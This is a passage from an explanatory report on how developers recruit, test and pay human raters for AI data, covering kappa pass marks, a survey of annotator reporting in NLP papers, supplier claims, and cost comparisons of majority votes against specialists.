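University researchers have used even stricter screening. In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a set of 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas in Chinese. Their raters needed at least a master's degree, preferably in language technology or a related field. Candidates then had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test and label 50 sample items in close agreement with an expert answer key. After training, they labelled another 50 items in a final exam with a similar pass mark.

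The pass mark for both sets of samples was a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75, where

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The number of right answers this requires depends on the mix of items. Suppose candidates label each item as acceptable or unacceptable. If half the items are acceptable, chance agreement is 50%, and a candidate needs to match the key on 44 of 50. If nine in ten are acceptable, chance agreement is 82%, and the candidate needs to match it on 48. A recruiter who sets a pass mark in kappa should therefore check how many right answers it requires on her own items.

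Two separate exams also reduce the role of luck. A candidate who would match the key on 80% of items in the long run has about a 10% chance of getting at least 44 right on one set of 50, but only a 1% chance of doing so on two different sets, if training doesn't improve her. A candidate who would match it on 92% has about a 90% chance of passing one set and about an 81% chance of passing both. Retakes increase the role of luck. With five attempts at one exam, the weaker candidate would have about a 42% chance of passing.

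However, answers to moral dilemmas can rarely be verified. The screening by Hao and colleagues can show whether raters understand the guidelines and apply them as the experts do, but neither it nor a degree can show that raters are accurate.

### How often researchers disclose who their raters are

Academic papers give a broader picture, though they describe researchers' own data, not the training data of large companies. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. It found that the papers gave information about raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but mentioned rater training for only 18.7%.

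The first figure is inflated because it includes 1,061 tasks that needed no special knowledge. Without those tasks, papers gave the raters' level of expertise for 78% of tasks. The table shows how practice changed.

| Share of tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers did the rating | 47% | 25% |
| Raters had specialised knowledge | 19% | 37% |
| Task needed no special knowledge | 58% | 32% |
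| Paper reports training, practice or trial tasks | 13% | 21% |
| Paper reports filtering out bad labels or raters | 28% | 24% |

Much of researchers' apparent move from crowds to experts reflects a change in the tasks. Among tasks where special knowledge could matter, the share with expert raters rose only from 46% to 55%. Even this rise is uncertain, because two people who classified the same task by level of expertise agreed only 52% of the time.

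Screening of crowd workers has also become more common. Papers reported it for about 52% of crowdsourced tasks in the earlier period and 72% in the later one. These shares may be somewhat too high, because a few of the screened groups could have mixed crowd workers with other people. More importantly, the survey counted either a qualification test or a minimum approval rating as screening, so it doesn't show how many projects tested anyone. Approval ratings seem to be much less useful than tests.

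Papers seem to mention raters' education for about 40% of tasks, but the AI model had instructions to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. Where papers did not describe raters as experts, they mentioned education for only about 12% of tasks.

Researchers may have taken steps that their papers don't report. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat missing details as a lack of transparency, and found that papers evaluating AI models disclosed less than papers creating datasets. Even full disclosure by their standards would not show which raters are accurate, because their 26 categories include agreement between raters but not accuracy against a verified answer key. They present one paper, on abusive comments in Indonesian and Malay, as an example of thorough reporting. The details they highlight include the 14 raters' nationalities, ages and languages, the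 use of screening questions, and a fairly low agreement score of 0.31, but these don't show which raters made the most mistakes.

### What suppliers offer

Many developers buy ratings from companies that recruit the raters. These companies have a commercial interest in making their raters sound well qualified, and credentials are easy to advertise. The experts for *XpertBench* came from Xpert, a platform that ByteDance wants to make the industry's leading provider of specialised data. Xpert's description mentions about 3,000 carefully selected experts, including graduates of leading universities and professionals with two to ten years of experience, but gives no measure of their accuracy.

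The supplier's stated range of experience starts at two years, but the project required three, so a supplier's general description may not match the people who work on a given project. A developer should ask for information about the raters she will actually get, including how many candidates took the test, how many passed, and how those who passed later did on hidden check items.

Suppliers can publish such data, as the study of skin lesions from Centaur Labs' app shows. A company may prefer to publish results that favour its product, but readers can at least examine the method. When a supplier states that all its raters have doctorates, readers have no comparable method to examine.

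### When cheaper raters can replace a specialist

Specialists can be expensive. In an invented example, a specialist charges $110 an hour and is right on 90% of items, while raters without a credential charge $30 an hour. Each item asks which of two answers is correct, and everyone works at the same speed.

For less than the price of the specialist, a developer could hire three cheaper raters and take a majority vote. If each is right with probability *a* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

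a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

She could also have two cheaper raters label each item and call in the specialist only when they disagree. The table shows the accuracy of both methods and the cost of the items one person could label in an hour.

| Accuracy of each cheaper rater | Vote of three ($90) | Two raters, with the specialist settling disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 59%, for $113 |
| 70% | 78% | 87%, for $106 |
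| 85% | 94% | 95%, for $88 |

With raters who are 85% accurate, both methods are cheaper and more accurate than the specialist alone. With 70% raters, the vote saves $20 but makes more than twice as many errors, and calling in the specialist saves almost nothing. With 40% raters, voting makes the labels worse, and hiring more of them would make the majority wrong more often. People can do worse than chance on two-option items when the wrong answer looks more convincing, for instance because it is fluent and confident.

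A test can change which method is best. If the cheaper raters come from a pool that averages 70% accuracy, choosing the top fifth with a 20-item test raises their average to about 79%. A majority vote of three of them is then right about 89% of the time, nearly as often as the specialist.

Shared mistakes weaken this result. Suppose a fifth of the items are deceptive, and raters get 85% of the ordinary items right but only 10% of the deceptive ones, for an average accuracy of 70%. A vote of three then reaches 76%, compared with 78% if their mistakes were independent. Adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 80%, because the majority will be wrong on nearly all the deceptive items. To exceed that, the developer would need someone who can recognise the deception.

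Developers should compare the cost per item rather than the hourly pay, because raters also differ in speed. If the three cheaper raters took almost twice as long as the specialist, as the medical student who labelled X-ray reports did, their vote would cost about $173 instead of $90.

### A procedure for choosing raters

A recruiter can start by finding out how badly outsiders do. She could give 50 verifiable items from the planned work to ten people with the credential and ten without it. If true accuracy varies by about 10 percentage points within each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is

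2.1 × √((10² + 6.5²) × 2/10) ≈ 11 points

where 6.5 points is the standard deviation due to luck on 50 items, and 2.1 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence with groups of this size. That is precise enough to recognise a gap of about 30 points, as on GPQA's science questions. It is not precise enough to interpret a gap of 5 points, since the true difference could lie anywhere between 6 points in favour of the outsiders and 16 points in favour of the specialists. At three minutes per item and the invented rates of pay, the trial costs $3,500.

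If people without the credential do badly, a developer should require it. The credential should be in the subject of the work and include a minimum amount of recent practice, to exclude people who rarely do that work. For mammograms, the minimum would be about 20 readings a week. The developer has little reason to also require seniority, publications or a famous employer, because these predict accuracy weakly among people who already qualify. Each extra requirement also leaves fewer people to choose from with a test.

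Where the gap in accuracy between people with and without the credential is small or unclear, a developer should let both groups take the same test. She then doesn't have to decide in advance whether, say, a nurse's training is relevant to a question about medication. She should still estimate each candidate's accuracy from both the candidate's score and the group's average, but the adjustment will be small if the gap is small.

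Everyone she considers should then label samples of the actual work, with an answer key that depends as little as possible on the experts' opinion. About 20 items are enough if candidates differ widely, but a group of similar specialists needs 50 or more. If candidates might use AI, the scores used for hiring should come from a supervised session.

Developers can give a cheap test before an expensive one, as in *XpertBench*. Suppose 100 specialists apply, the exam takes one hour and the trial task takes two. Paying everyone $110 an hour for both would cost $33,000. If only the best 40 on the exam go on to the trial, the cost falls to $19,800. But an exam that is too strict may exclude people who have slightly less textbook knowledge but are better at the work.

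The recruiter should keep measuring accuracy after hiring. If one item in 20 is a hidden check item, she can see whether raters' test scores predict their accuracy on the job. She should score rare and common cases separately. Few researchers seem to work this way. In the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, papers reported filtering out bad labels or raters, by check items or any other method, for only about a quarter of all tasks.

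Hiring a few people who narrowly failed the test would also show whether the cut-off is too strict. This would be expensive for a small project but reasonable for a supplier that tests thousands of people a year.

If the work has no right answer, the recruiter can test whether candidates understand the guidelines and give the same answer when an item comes up twice. She should not call the result accuracy. If the project wants varied opinions, she should avoid rejecting people just for disagreeing with the majority.

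### Objections to testing everyone

Developers pay for testing the applicants they reject as well as those they hire. Giving a one-hour, 20-item test to the pool of 100 applicants, whose average accuracy is 70%, costs $3,000 at $30 an hour. Using the test to choose 20 people raises the average accuracy of those hired by 9.3 points. If each of them labels 1,000 items, the developer gets about 1,860 more correct labels. Each additional correct label therefore costs about $1.60, compared with $1.50 for an ordinary label.

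Testing is less worthwhile for specialists, because they cost more and differ less in accuracy. Testing 100 of them at $110 an hour costs $11,000, and if their accuracy averages 85% with a spread of 5 points, selecting by test score raises it by only about 4 points. If each selected specialist labels 1,000 items, each additional correct label costs about $14, compared with $5.50 for an ordinary label. At 5,000 items each, it costs less than $3. A developer with a short project and a uniform group of specialists could reasonably skip the test and rely on check items. These figures exclude the cost of writing the test, which can be thousands of dollars but is incurred only once if the questions don't leak.

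Testing delays the work, which may matter to developers in a hurry, but a supplier can avoid most of the delay by keeping a pool of people who have recently passed tests in common subjects. Alternatively, applicants can start paid work immediately, beginning with 50 items whose correct answers are already known. This takes about two and a half hours per person, or $7,500 for all 100 applicants at $30 an hour. It costs more than the short test but gives a more reliable score.

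Applicants complain instead that companies often expect them to take tests for free. If 100 people take a one-hour test for 20 jobs, the rejected applicants lose 80 hours in total. Unpaid tests may also put off the people with the best alternatives, including busy specialists. Paying people to take the test, as *QuALITY* did, is fairer and probably gives better information, since people who earn almost nothing have little reason to try. Recruiters can discourage people from clicking through a test just for the money by making payment depend on passing simple attention checks.

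Experienced professionals might refuse to take a test. The life scientists in the workshops hardly objected to being tested, but the researchers were not deciding whom to hire. A short paid trial of real cases may seem less insulting to a senior doctor than an exam, and it more closely resembles the work.

Some customers insist on licensed raters regardless of test results. The developer can hire only licence holders and still test them, as the Chinese project on retinal photographs did. It could also ask customers for test items from their own records and show them how licensed and unlicensed raters scored. If the unlicensed raters do equally well, the customer can decide whether the licence is worth the extra cost.
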